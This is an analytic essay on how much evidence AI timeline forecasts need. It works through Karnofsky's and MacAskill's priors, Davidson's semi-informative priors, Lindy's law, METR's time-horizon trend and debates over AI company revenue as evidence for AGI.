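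Karnofsky said that a similar argument came close to capturing his own biggest past doubt. He put it in terms of centuries because he was claiming a 15–30% chance that this century is the most important one. That range starts from a two-thirds chance that transformative AI arrives this century. If it does, he guessed there is at least a 50% chance that humans soon stop being the main force in world events, which brings the figure to a third. If that happens, he guessed there is at least a 50% chance that whatever takes over can create a stable, galaxy-wide civilization lasting billions of years, which brings it to a sixth. He rounded these figures down to 30% and 15%.

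Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the total is between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, so the prior for any one of them is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Starting from 1 in 100,000, Karnofsky's claim would need a Bayes factor of roughly 18,000 to 43,000. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the prior falls below 1 in 10 million and the required factor would be in the millions.

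Karnofsky raised the prior by asking when a galaxy-wide civilization would begin. For most of the past there were few people and hardly any cumulative technological progress. Civilization is only about 10,000 years old, and people have already built computers and explored the solar system. He therefore thought it reasonable to expect a galactic civilization to begin within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give a 10% chance that it begins within the next 100. Either assumption gives each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance. That was already the most favorable end of his range, but he now had a better reason for it. The figure also no longer shrinks as the imagined future gets longer, because the extra billions of years come after the civilization has begun and don't add centuries in which it could begin.

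MacAskill objected to building such an advantage for early people into the prior, as the philosopher Toby Ord had proposed. He argued that the results of Ord's prior depend heavily on the reference class, and that it would have predicted that the most influential people were very likely already dead. But he accepted some of the same considerations as evidence, and thought rapid growth was the strongest of them. If the world economy grew by only 2% a year for 10,000 years, then for every atom in the galaxy there would be 10<sup>19</sup> times the output of today's entire economy. Fast growth must therefore be a brief phase. Anyone who thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in such a phase should give at least a 10% chance that it falls within our period of 10,000 years or so. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that 10% is again 1 in 1,000 per century.

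The two authors are closer than their conclusions suggest. They still disagree mainly about whether anything distinguishes this century from the next 99. MacAskill thinks later people will be better placed to do good, because knowledge keeps improving. For example, an educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that werewolves lived in Belgium, and would have done more good by passing money on to us than by spending it.

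Raising a prior of 1 in 1,000 to 15% takes a Bayes factor of about 180, and raising it to 30% takes about 430. Karnofsky described the gap as roughly a hundredfold and conceded that there was "still a burden of proof". Five independent pieces of evidence with a factor of 3 each would give a combined factor of 243, so this burden is far more manageable than a factor of 10 million. However, most arguments about AI share assumptions, such as that research will keep its present pace, so they are far from independent.

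The higher figure of 430 is probably too large. Karnofsky calculated the prior of 1 in 1,000 for the launch of a galactic civilization, which corresponds to his 15%. His 30% is for the weaker claim that humans stop being the main force in world events, which should therefore have a higher prior.

He also noted that growth at the current rate can't last more than about another 80 centuries. If the decisive century has to fall in that period, the prior rises to about 1 in 80, and the factors drop to about 14 and 34. But someone who reached 1 in 1,000 through MacAskill's argument about growth can't make this adjustment, because they have already used the fact that fast growth is temporary.

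### Decades of failure to build AGI

None of these priors uses the fact that people are trying to build AGI. Davidson's (2021) report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, starts from that fact and ignores nearly everything else about AI. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI research began at Dartmouth, and who hears each year how much effort researchers are putting in and that nobody has yet built AGI. He asks what this person should have believed about AGI in 2021.

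The method comes from Laplace's sunrise problem. Someone who knows nothing except that the sun has risen on each of the past *N* days wants to know how likely it is to rise tomorrow. Laplace assumed that the chance of sunrise is fixed but unknown, and treated every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the outset. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). This equals the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

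Applied to AGI, this rule treats each year of research as a trial that succeeds or fails. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 66, and the chance of success by 2036 is about 20%. Davidson thought this was much too high. Under the same rule, researchers in 1956 would have had a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on the unit of time, since using months as trials raises the ten-year chance from 91% to 99%.

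He therefore replaced Laplace's 50% with a *first-trial probability*, the chance of success in the first year of trying. If this is 1/*N*, and *n* years have since failed, the chance of success in the next year is

$$\frac{1}{N+n/v}$$

Here *v* is the number of imagined successes before the record began. It controls how quickly failures lower the estimate, and Davidson usually set it at 1, as in the sunrise problem. With *v* = 1, the chance of success within the first *N* − 1 years is 50%.

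The first-trial probability matters most, and Davidson estimated it from four reference classes. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific and engineering fields had achieved, in a median of 75 years. After allowing for the failures that such a list omits, he suggested a 25% chance of success within a century, or a first-trial probability of 1/300. Technologies that transform work and society have been rare, so he thought the figure should be below 1/130. Notable open conjectures in mathematics each have about a 1/170 chance of being solved per year, but he doubted that they resemble AGI. He also checked that the same method wouldn't predict too many other revolutionary inventions, which suggested a limit of about 1/100. He settled on 1/300, within a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and called all these arguments fairly weak.

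Take 1/300 and the 65 failed years from 1956 to 2020. The chance of success in the next year is 1 in 365. The chance that at least one of the next 15 years succeeds is

$$1-\frac{364}{365}\times\frac{365}{366}\times\cdots\times\frac{378}{379}=\frac{15}{379}\approx 4.0\%$$

Davidson's own figure for success by the end of 2036 is 4.2%, because he counted one more year. If researchers had only just started, their chance of success in the first 15 years would be 4.8%. The decades of failure again lower the chance only slightly, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries had no reason to expect it by 2020.

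For fergusq's prior to come out below 1% for the ten years from 2026, the first-trial probability would have to be lower than about 1/1,000, which means that in 1956 AGI would have seemed as likely as not to take more than a thousand years. A figure of 0.3% would require a first-trial probability of about 1/3,000, the lowest value Davidson thought anyone could easily justify. Since fergusq was talking about superintelligence, a lower figure than for AGI makes sense, but it has to come from a belief about how hard the problem is.

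Dating the effort to build AGI from earlier doesn't change the estimate much if years are weighted by their technological progress. Counting every year from 5000 BC equally as a failed trial cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%, but Davidson's weighting raises it to about 3%.

#### Counting researchers and computation

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort when a field is growing fast. In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years that researchers have spent on AI. Davidson estimated that this total was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general. More trials therefore fit into each year, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%.

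Another version counts 1% increases in the most computation used to develop a single AI system. GPT-3, the largest system at the time, cost about $4.6 million to train. Davidson assumed that the price of computation would fall a hundredfold by 2036, while spending on the largest system would reach between $100 million and $100 billion. This gave a central estimate of 15%. About a third of that came from speculative comparisons with the human brain and evolution, which he admitted departed somewhat from the spirit of his report.

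Davidson calls the whole approach an outside view because it uses no account of how anyone would build AGI. In the strict sense, only the reference classes behind the first-trial probability are an outside view. The versions that count researchers and computation also extrapolate measured trends, so someone who distrusts extrapolation can fairly reject their higher figures and stay with 4%.

Davidson combined the three versions, with a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His more extreme choices gave between 1% and 18% for 2036.

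#### The same calculation from 2026

If nobody had built AGI by the end of 2025, there would have been 70 failed years. A first-trial probability of 1/300 would then give a 3.9% chance for the next 15 years, almost the same as before. The chance by the end of 2036 would fall to 2.9%, mainly because only 11 years would remain instead of 16. Davidson calculated in advance that his combined estimate would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% in this situation.

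A forecaster in 2026 who gives AGI even odds by 2036 therefore needs a Bayes factor of about 21. Even odds by the end of 2030 would require about 74 if one counts calendar years, and perhaps half that if one counts researchers. These burdens are serious, but far smaller than MacAskill's 10 million.

The combined figure of 4.6% also relies on 2021 projections, some of which are out of date. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so spending had already passed Davidson's conservative assumption for 2036. Anyone updating the calculation would have to count the extra computation as failed trials and estimate how much further spending could rise.

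Davidson's calculation leaves out everything AI systems have learned to do. He listed this as a weakness and thought it made his near-term probabilities too high, since the systems of 2021 were not nearly as capable as AGI. The same omission can make the probabilities too low once systems improve. In both cases, what AI systems can do is evidence for updating the prior, and a forecaster who has already raised the prior because of it should not count it again.

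#### Objections to the method

*Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), Epoch AI's illustrated guide to Davidson's report, presents his model as a sequence of trials that each succeed or fail. A commenter on a LessWrong post of the guide, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, objected that AI research had no clear first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability, and concluded that the prior was "useless".

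The 1 in 300 chance assigned to 1956 is a compact way of saying that AGI had about a 25% chance of arriving within a century and a 50% chance within three, although no particular event that year had a 1 in 300 chance of producing it. Someone who finds talk of first trials meaningless can choose those percentages directly and get the same forecast for 2036. Davidson also tried models in which AGI needs many separate achievements. When he kept the chance of success within a century the same, his 4.2% estimate rose to between 5% and 7%. The 25% is still a judgment, which is the weak point of the calculation.

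A commenter on Davidson's forum post, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, pointed out that the same prior should apply to other ambitious technologies, such as mind reading or keeping people alive indefinitely. This is a good test, since a method that made all of them likely would be worthless. If ten projects were as old as AI research and each had a first-trial probability of 1/300, we would expect about 0.27 successes in the next ten years. That seems high if each success would transform the world, but not absurd. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the figure is about 0.57, so Davidson's reluctance to go higher is understandable.

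### From these priors to Karnofsky's forecasts

Karnofsky used Davidson's results to measure how much evidence his own forecasts still needed. Applying the odds form of Bayes' rule to the two sets of probabilities gives the factors below.

| By | Davidson's prior (range) | Karnofsky in 2021 | Bayes factor from the central prior | Bayes factor across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% (1–18%) | 10% | 1.3 | 11 to none |
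| 2060 | 13% (3–25%) | 50% | 6.7 | 32 to 3 |
| 2100 | 20% (5–35%) | two thirds | 8 | 38 to 4 |

Karnofsky's figure for 2036 needs almost no evidence beyond the prior, and it is below the prior at the top of Davidson's range. The later dates need more evidence, but two independent pieces, each with a Bayes factor of 3, would be enough to reach even odds by 2060. These numbers support Karnofsky's conclusion that someone who brings in details about AI does not bear an enormous burden of proof. If anything, the required factors are slightly too high, because Davidson's definition of AGI requires matching people at every task, and AI could transform the world without doing that.

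The table also shows that the disagreement lies between 2036 and 2060, where Karnofsky put about 40 percentage points of probability and Davidson's central estimates put only five. Davidson's method can't concentrate probability that much, because it spreads it fairly evenly over trials and keeps a long tail of very late dates. To justify his figure, Karnofsky needed evidence about how close researchers were and how fast they were moving, which he left to later essays.

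#### Why counting centuries gives a heavier burden

The factor of 8 by 2100 is far below the 180 to 430 for the most important century, even though both concern the same hundred years, partly because the two priors use different facts. The count of centuries treats this century much like any of the next thousand. Davidson's count starts when people began trying to build AGI, so a few coming decades are a large share of the whole effort.

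The other reason is that the claims are different. Transformative AI could arrive this century without making it the most important one. If someone accepts both Davidson's 20% for AGI by 2100 and the prior of 1 in 1,000 for a galactic civilization starting this century, they must think AGI has at most a 1 in 200 chance of leading to such a civilization this century. Karnofsky thought the chance was at least 1 in 4. His final probability of 1 in 6 is about 167 times the prior. Raising the chance of AGI from 20% to two thirds accounts for a factor of 3.3, and the remaining factor of 50 comes from what he expected to happen after AGI.

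So most of the burden in the century argument falls on claims about the consequences of AI. People can doubt those claims and still expect AI to arrive soon. They might think that ten more revolutions as large as AI will follow before civilization takes its final form, and that any of them could be the decisive one. A supporter of Karnofsky could answer that AI able to automate research might bring several of those revolutions within the same century. That answer is still about the consequences of AI and doesn't directly bear on whether AI will arrive by 2060.

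MacAskill's version is even further from a forecast about technology. He notes that a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole course of history, but couldn't have known it, would not have been influential in his sense. By the same reasoning, AGI could arrive in 2035 and determine the course of history without anyone alive today being able to affect the result. Citing his factor of 10 million against a short timeline therefore applies it to a claim he was not assessing. It does apply to the argument that, because AI is coming soon, money spent now will do more good than money spent at any other time.

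### Economic growth as a prior for both sides

The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about two centuries. Karnofsky thought that the AI he was describing might raise growth to 100% a year or more. Someone who takes the past two centuries as the reference class will find such a change extremely unlikely. They can add that growth should already be speeding up if the change were close, but in 2021 it was stagnating in the most developed economies.

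Over thousands of years, however, growth has mostly accelerated, and the economy has expanded more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. The economist David Roodman fitted a model to this long history in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an Open Philanthropy analysis, and its projection implied explosive growth some time between 2043 and 2065. On this view, steady growth is the exception that needs explaining.

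Both sides are citing a record, so neither can claim to be the only one taking the outside view. But the long record is less solid than the dates suggest. Economists disagree about whether it shows continuous acceleration or a few separate eras, each with faster growth than the last. Roodman warned that his model couldn't fully accommodate a change as sudden as the industrial revolution, and that readers should take its projection loosely. There is also reason to doubt that the old pattern will resume. In the past, more wealth supported more people, who produced more ideas and more wealth. Now people tend to have fewer children as they get richer, which breaks the cycle unless machines can take over the work. Predicting explosive growth from the long record therefore requires assuming something like transformative AI, so the prediction isn't independent evidence that such AI is coming.

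Karnofsky used the growth record only to argue against a heavy burden, which is reasonable. In another Open Philanthropy report, Davidson looked at whether AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year before 2100, and concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible. That is far from showing that explosive growth is likely, but it means that two centuries of steady growth can't justify a prior close to zero for the whole century.

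He conceded that the argument from steady growth was reasonable and said it made him especially skeptical of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier. How much the argument should count depends on what one expects the last years before transformative AI to look like. Growth should rise well in advance if earlier systems gradually take over large parts of the economy, but it could look normal until shortly before if most of the effect comes only once AI can do nearly all of the work. Suppose the steady growth of 2021 was half as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. That would lower Davidson's 8% to about 4%, and reaching Karnofsky's 10% would then take evidence favoring arrival by a factor of 2.6.

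The concession matters more now than when he made it. His case for a light burden was mostly about 2060 and 2100, so someone who forecasts AGI by 2030 can't rely on it alone. They would also need to explain why growth has not yet changed much, or show that it has begun to change.

### Whether the "too wild" reaction is too general

Karnofsky's last complaint was that many versions of the reaction would apply to almost any large claim. Some people demand overwhelming evidence before they believe anything that sounds wild, or that resembles the many past claims to be working on the world's most important problem. He called this a dangerous way to reason because some people will presumably live in the most important century, and we should distrust a habit of thought that would reliably lead them to conclude that they don't.

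His own start-up example shows that this can't be quite right. An investor who doubted every founder's promises would have been wrong about Google, yet Karnofsky still thought it fair to start from the low success rate of start-ups. A rule that works in nearly every case will fail in an exceptional one whenever the evidence for the exception is weak, and this alone is no reason to drop the rule.

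The complaint is much stronger against someone who won't let evidence change the answer. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 centuries is decisive, and the people in it see evidence that would appear in only 1 of every 200 ordinary centuries. That evidence would also appear in about five ordinary centuries, so people who see it should give their own century about a one in six chance of being decisive, which is close to Karnofsky's figure. If they still say 1 in 1,000, they are ignoring that evidence.

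It is hard to say whether the evidence about AI is that rare. Nearly every century has something unique about it, and clever people can usually explain why it matters more than anything before. MacAskill quotes Li Si, an adviser in ancient China who urged the king of Qin to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". Qin went on to unify China, so Li Si had good reason to think the moment important, but few people today would call it the most important in history. To estimate how often such false alarms occur, one would have to count the people in ordinary centuries who had a case as good as the present one, including those whose arguments nobody wrote down.

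## The case for putting the burden on those who expect the trend to break

Davidson's priors deliberately leave out what AI systems have learned to do, and the systems have learned a great deal since 2021. In 2025 and 2026, several writers argued that this progress had shifted the burden of proof. AI has improved at a fairly steady pace for years, so they take continued improvement at that pace as the default forecast and think anyone who expects it to stop should explain why.

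People have long reasoned this way about other technologies. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. In 1995, someone who expected the doubling to continue could point to the record, while someone who expected it to stop by 2000 would have needed a reason. The skeptic could have argued that a transistor can't be smaller than an atom, but working out when that limit would matter took some physics.

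### Long timelines that became short

In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Helen Toner (2025), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, recalls that arguing for human-level AI before 2050 used to require strong evidence. She mentions a 2016 post that used 8,500 words to defend a chance of just over 10% by 2036. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought very advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years and wanted to start preparing. Their opponents answered that nothing suggested it would come in the next 30 years, and that present problems such as bias and surveillance deserved the attention.

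In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord describes what has changed since then. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Many firm believers in long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. As an example of a long timeline, Ord cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Over five years, the average forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about 5.

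Someone who dismisses the possibility of AGI within 20 years therefore disagrees with both camps as Ord describes them, and can expect to be asked for reasons first. The shift in expert opinion makes early AGI more probable only to the extent that expert opinion is good evidence.

A commenter on Toner's post thought timelines had shortened only among people she knew in tech circles. Not long before, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI would soon replace them. They laughed, and one said "not in our lifetimes". The commenter conceded that the physicists might not know the latest AI, but thought people in tech underestimated how hard physics is.

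AI researchers are divided too. Fortune (2025) reported that most academics in the field appeared to agree with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI. In a survey of AI researchers that year, 76% doubted that current approaches would lead to AGI. The survey doesn't refute Toner, because someone can doubt current approaches and still expect a new one to succeed within 20 years. But it does show that experts disagree about the trend that short timelines usually rely on.

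### Whether caution still favors long timelines

Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, argues from evidence rather than expert opinion. He is writing for people he calls epistemically conservative, who distrust hunches and long chains of argument and want to see clear empirical trends. He shares some of these instincts. He thinks these instincts might have favored long timelines five or ten years ago, because AI had no natural measure of progress like temperature in climate science.

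Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Bio Anchors* compared projected computing power with estimates of what the human brain uses, and reached a median date of around 2052 for transformative AI. Schubert admires the report but considers it too dependent on theory, because its answer moved by decades depending on whether it compared training an AI to a human lifetime of learning or to all of evolution. He prefers tests of what AI systems can do, such as those run by METR, a nonprofit research organization. He puts most weight on revenue, because observing that people are paying more and more for AI takes very little theory. Very long timelines would require this growth to slow dramatically, and he thinks that "those who claim that have the burden of proof".

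Schubert accepts that the trend could break because new technical obstacles arise or governments intervene, but he argues that expecting a break is no longer the cautious position.

Cautious people also value expert surveys, but one such survey fits Schubert's case less well. The Forecasting Research Institute asked economists to imagine that by 2030 AI outperformed the best humans in research, coding and leadership and could do nearly all physical tasks. The economists still projected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. Schubert gives this little weight, partly because he thinks economists have hardly considered how AI affects growth. Kevin Kuruc, a commenter on the post, objected that the institute seemed to have picked economists who work on that question. Mathers, another commenter, pointed out that the survey is compatible with short timelines if economists don't believe AGI would transform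 growth. That is right, because the survey is about the consequences of AI and not its date of arrival. But if AGI could arrive without much effect on the economy, economic figures such as revenue become a weaker guide to when it will arrive.

### Lindy's law

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander challenges skeptics who say that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, which are S-shaped curves that rise faster and faster and then flatten out. Alexander agrees that they do. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, and the airspeed record rose through several generations of engine before stopping at about 3,500 km/h. But one can't tell from the slogan when a curve will flatten, and he lists forecasters who expected it too early.

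The best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. Alexander therefore says that anyone who claims AI will never reach some frightening level must give their own model of AI progress, covering factors such as data center growth and better algorithms, and say where the existing models go wrong. If they instead treat AI as a black box, they must explain why they don't start from *Lindy's law*, the rule that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far.

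Alexander illustrates the rule with a geyser. If a sign says the geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, a visitor who knows nothing else about geysers shouldn't expect an eruption in the next hour. If the sign says ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

To derive the rule, suppose that a trend will last *L* years in total and that we come across it at a random moment in its life. If the trend is now *a* years old, the fraction of its life that has passed is *a*/*L*, and this is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend will end within *t* more years if *L* is less than *a* + *t*, which means that the fraction already passed is greater than *a*/(*a* + *t*). The probability of that is

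$$1-\frac{a}{a+t}=\frac{t}{a+t}$$

Alexander dates the current trend in AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The formula gives a 22% (2/9) chance that it ends within two more years, 42% within five, 50% within seven and 59% within ten. The median remaining life is therefore seven years, but the mean is infinite because the formula allows for a few enormously long trends.

These figures favor skeptics more than Alexander's tone suggests. Under Lindy's law, the trend has an even chance of ending by 2033, so someone who thinks it will probably be over by 2035 agrees with the law. The law puts the burden of proof only on people who are confident that the trend will break early, or who say that AI will never reach a level that a few more years of the same progress would bring.

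#### When the rule fails

The derivation assumes that we arrive at a random moment and know nothing else about how long the trend might last. Alexander limits the rule to "true ignorance". People know how long humans live, for example, so they don't expect a 90-year-old to live another 90 years. Yarrow Bouchard gives the similar example of a car that has traveled 100 meters but can't travel another 100 because there is a wall 10 meters ahead.

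Bouchard also objected that someone who applied the rule to a show every night would still predict on the last night that the run was only half over. This is true but not a fault in the rule, because a median forecast should be too low half the time and too high the other half. The same person would have predicted too short a run on every night of the first half.

The choice of starting date is a more serious problem, because the rule provides no way to make it. The chance that the trend ends within two years is 18% if it began in 2017, but about 44% if it began in 2024, when progress on some measures sped up.

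Lindy's law also doesn't specify which process to apply it to. It is closely related to Laplace's sunrise rule, which gives a 20% chance that a run of seven good years ends within the next two. Davidson applied a modified version of Laplace's rule to the years without AGI, which are also a long-lasting process. After 70 such years, Lindy's law gives a 12.5% chance that AGI arrives within the next ten. Applied to the rise in AI capabilities, it gives a 41% chance that the rise continues for another ten years, which many people think would be more than enough to produce AGI. If they are right, the two results contradict each other. Each calculation leaves out the record used in the other, and a forecaster who knows both records is no longer in a state of true ignorance.

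Alexander's demand is still reasonable when a skeptic rejects every model of AI progress as guesswork and then confidently predicts a break. Someone who claims to know nothing about what drives the trend has no basis for saying it is about to end.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measured trend is in METR's *time horizon*. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes 50% of the time.

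*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gave about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

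The January figures imply that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) then cut recent values by up to 20%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for the stricter horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time.

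Schubert wrote that, if the trend continued, AI could be doing tasks that take people a month "within a few years". A commenter, Josh Thorsteinson, calculated that it would be much sooner. A working month is about 160 hours, which is 3.3 doublings from a horizon of 16 hours. That takes ten months if the horizon doubles every three months, and 13 if it doubles every four.

METR can't check this prediction because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The most cited trend in the debate therefore can't show whether progress has continued or slowed since the spring of 2026. Another measure is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 150 on it, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later (Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026). This rise of about 16 points a year is close to the pace since 2024, so there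 was no visible break by September.

#### Critics of the measurements

Schubert concedes that METR's tasks are unusually well defined and that the results may not carry over to messier work, as some METR researchers also acknowledge. In a comment on Schubert's post, Bouchard cited harsher critics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, called it misguided to use the graph to predict future AI capabilities. Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University, found so many compounding errors in the method that he thought the graph should not change anyone's beliefs.

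Witkin is claiming a Bayes factor of 1, meaning that the graph would have looked the same whether or not AI was getting better at long tasks. This is a much stronger claim than that the measurements contain errors. If METR had overstated the length of every task by the same proportion, all the horizons would be too long but the doubling time would be unchanged. To produce the whole trend, the error would have to grow more than 250-fold between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview. Some growth in the error is plausible, because AI companies may increasingly train their models on work that resembles the tests, but it is hard to believe that this explains the whole trend.

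Another commenter, Matrice Jacobine, replied that other organizations had found a doubling time of about four months on different tasks. Bouchard answered that one of them had simply applied METR's method. A second study, from the FutureTech lab at MIT, gave full marks for above-average work and included only tasks whose instructions contained all the relevant information. Jacobine pointed out that the first group had used new tasks and new human testers. That makes it less likely that the trend comes from METR's particular choices, but tasks neat enough to score may still all differ from ordinary jobs in the same way.

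### Revenue and the demand for a cause

Revenue avoids this problem because customers pay for help with their actual work. AI companies usually report *annualized* revenue, which is roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Anthropic's rose from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in the spring of 2026. Reuters reported that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026). Axios gave a similar figure for OpenAI, based on unnamed sources (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, September 2026). The two companies count revenue differently, so their totals are not strictly comparable. Together they come to only about 0.1% of world output, which helps explain why such fast growth has barely affected world economic growth.

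Some skeptics attribute the revenue to hype. Schubert thinks hype is more likely to mislead investors than customers, because people who use AI every day are unlikely to be badly wrong about its value to them.

Bouchard objects that revenue growth is compatible with an investment bubble, or with narrow AI products that are useful but never lead to AGI. Knowing whether the growth will continue requires knowing what is causing it. If a car kept accelerating, it would eventually exceed the speed of light, but nobody expects that, because people understand cars. Bouchard calls extrapolation without a causal explanation "mysticism" and quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who said that people offered a trend without a good account of its cause are "being told a wizard did it".

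Bouchard then extended the trend in Anthropic's own revenue, which had multiplied by 300 in three years. At that rate, it would reach $9 trillion in 2029 and $2.7 quadrillion in 2032, or 24 times the world's current annual output of about $111 trillion. World output usually grows by 3% to 4% a year, and it would have to grow by about 70% a year to match that revenue by 2032. Both growth rates are measured trends, but they can't both continue. A forecaster has to decide which one will break, and can't do that from the graphs alone.

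Bouchard made the same point with Jersey Mike's, an American sandwich chain whose sales grew from $2.68 billion in 2022 to $4.2 billion in 2025. If it kept growing at that rate, the chain would eventually outgrow the US economy. (Bouchard said this would take 30 years, but it would take about 60.) One could then argue that only a company with AGI could become so large, so sandwich sales are evidence of AGI. The argument is absurd because it assumes the trend will reach a level that would require AGI, then treats the trend as evidence that AGI is coming.

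Lindy's law doesn't help here. Under the law, a trend that has lasted three years has a one in three chance of lasting another six, which implies a one in three chance that Anthropic will earn many times the output of today's world economy by 2032. Anyone who finds this ridiculous is using knowledge about economies, and the law applies only when we lack that kind of knowledge.

Another of Bouchard's examples, that investors can't make money just by buying whatever shares have risen over the past three years, is less convincing because share prices are a special case. If investors could foresee that a share would keep rising, they would buy it now, and the price would rise at once. Nothing similar stops a company's revenue from growing at a predictable rate.

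#### The next few doublings

One participant in the discussion replied that the trend does not have to continue indefinitely. On this view, people pay more for language models as the models become more like AGI, so the question is whether revenue will grow large enough to be a strong sign of AGI. Another participant estimated very roughly that the world spends $35 trillion a year on knowledge work and that AI is worth about six times what its users pay. AI revenue of around $6 trillion a year would then correspond to AI replacing all of that work, and even $1 trillion to $3 trillion would be fairly strong evidence of AGI.

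Anthropic's revenue would have to double four times to grow from $65 billion to $1 trillion, between six and seven times to reach $6 trillion, and nearly eleven times to match today's world output. Bouchard's impossible figures are therefore well beyond the range that matters to the other side. If Anthropic's revenue keeps doubling every four or five months, its average pace since 2023, it would reach $1 trillion around the end of 2027.

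Anthropic's revenue will probably grow more slowly than its three-year average. A commenter called JoshYou quoted an analysis of fast-growing software companies, in which growth rates tended to fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubled. If Anthropic starts from its three-year average and slows down in the same way, four doublings would take two to three years instead of about a year and a half. If the growth rate halves each time, the fifth doubling would take more than two years and the sixth more than four. An ordinary slowdown would therefore hardly delay the first $1 trillion in revenue, but it could put off $6 trillion for a decade or so.

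JoshYou quoted these data to show how unusual the AI companies are. OpenAI and Anthropic had kept growing by more than 100% a year after passing several billion dollars in revenue, and the analysis found no other software company that grew so fast at that size. Bouchard instead relied on Anthropic's own plans, citing a leaked projection of only about $150 billion in revenue in 2029. The company knows its business well, but its forecasts have also been too low. Amodei said that it had planned for revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but they grew at an annualized rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026 (Clubic, May 2026, *"It surprised us"*).

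Bouchard offered small bets that Anthropic's annualized revenue would be below $125 billion at the end of 2026 and below $200 billion on June 1, 2027. These are good tests. If revenue kept growing at its three-year pace from $65 billion at the end of July, it would reach roughly $140 billion by the end of December, so Bouchard could easily lose the first bet.

#### Causes on both sides

Bouchard is right that a graph alone can't explain where a trend will go, but many people with short timelines do offer causes. They expect larger data centers, better algorithms and, eventually, AI that speeds up AI research. The objection works against forecasts based only on revenue charts. It also applies to skeptics, since "this trend will soon flatten" is a forecast about the same graph and needs a causal explanation just as much.

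Some skeptics give a specific reason to expect the trend to break. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* quotes an estimate by Toby Ord about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ord calculated that developers would need about a million times the total computation used to train xAI's Grok 4 to gain as much from this method as from one step between generations of GPT. That would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips used to train Grok 4 with five entire data centers. This is the kind of argument Alexander asks for, because other people can check its assumptions. The expected slowdown hasn't yet appeared in Epoch's index. Ord's estimate may have been too pessimistic, developers may have found improvements elsewhere, or the slowdown may come later. According to a 2026 discussion thread on the Effective Altruism Forum,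 Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

### From a rising measure to AGI

Even a trend that continues may not lead to AGI. Michael Goff, commenting on Schubert's post, recalled that researchers once thought a machine able to beat every human at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Computers kept improving at chess until Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but Deep Blue could only play chess. A forecaster in 1980 could have correctly predicted this improvement and still been wrong to expect AGI from it.

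For people who rely on trends, most of the probability of AGI by a given date comes from multiplying the chance that the trend continues until then by the chance that AI at the level it would reach counts as AGI. Lindy's law gives a seven-year trend a 64% chance of lasting another four years, to about the end of 2030. Someone who thinks AI would then have a 50% chance of being AGI gets a product of 32%, and someone who thinks the chance is 10% gets 6%. Both accept Alexander's default, and neither expects the trend to break. They disagree only about the second probability, and people with short timelines still have to give reasons for their estimate of it.

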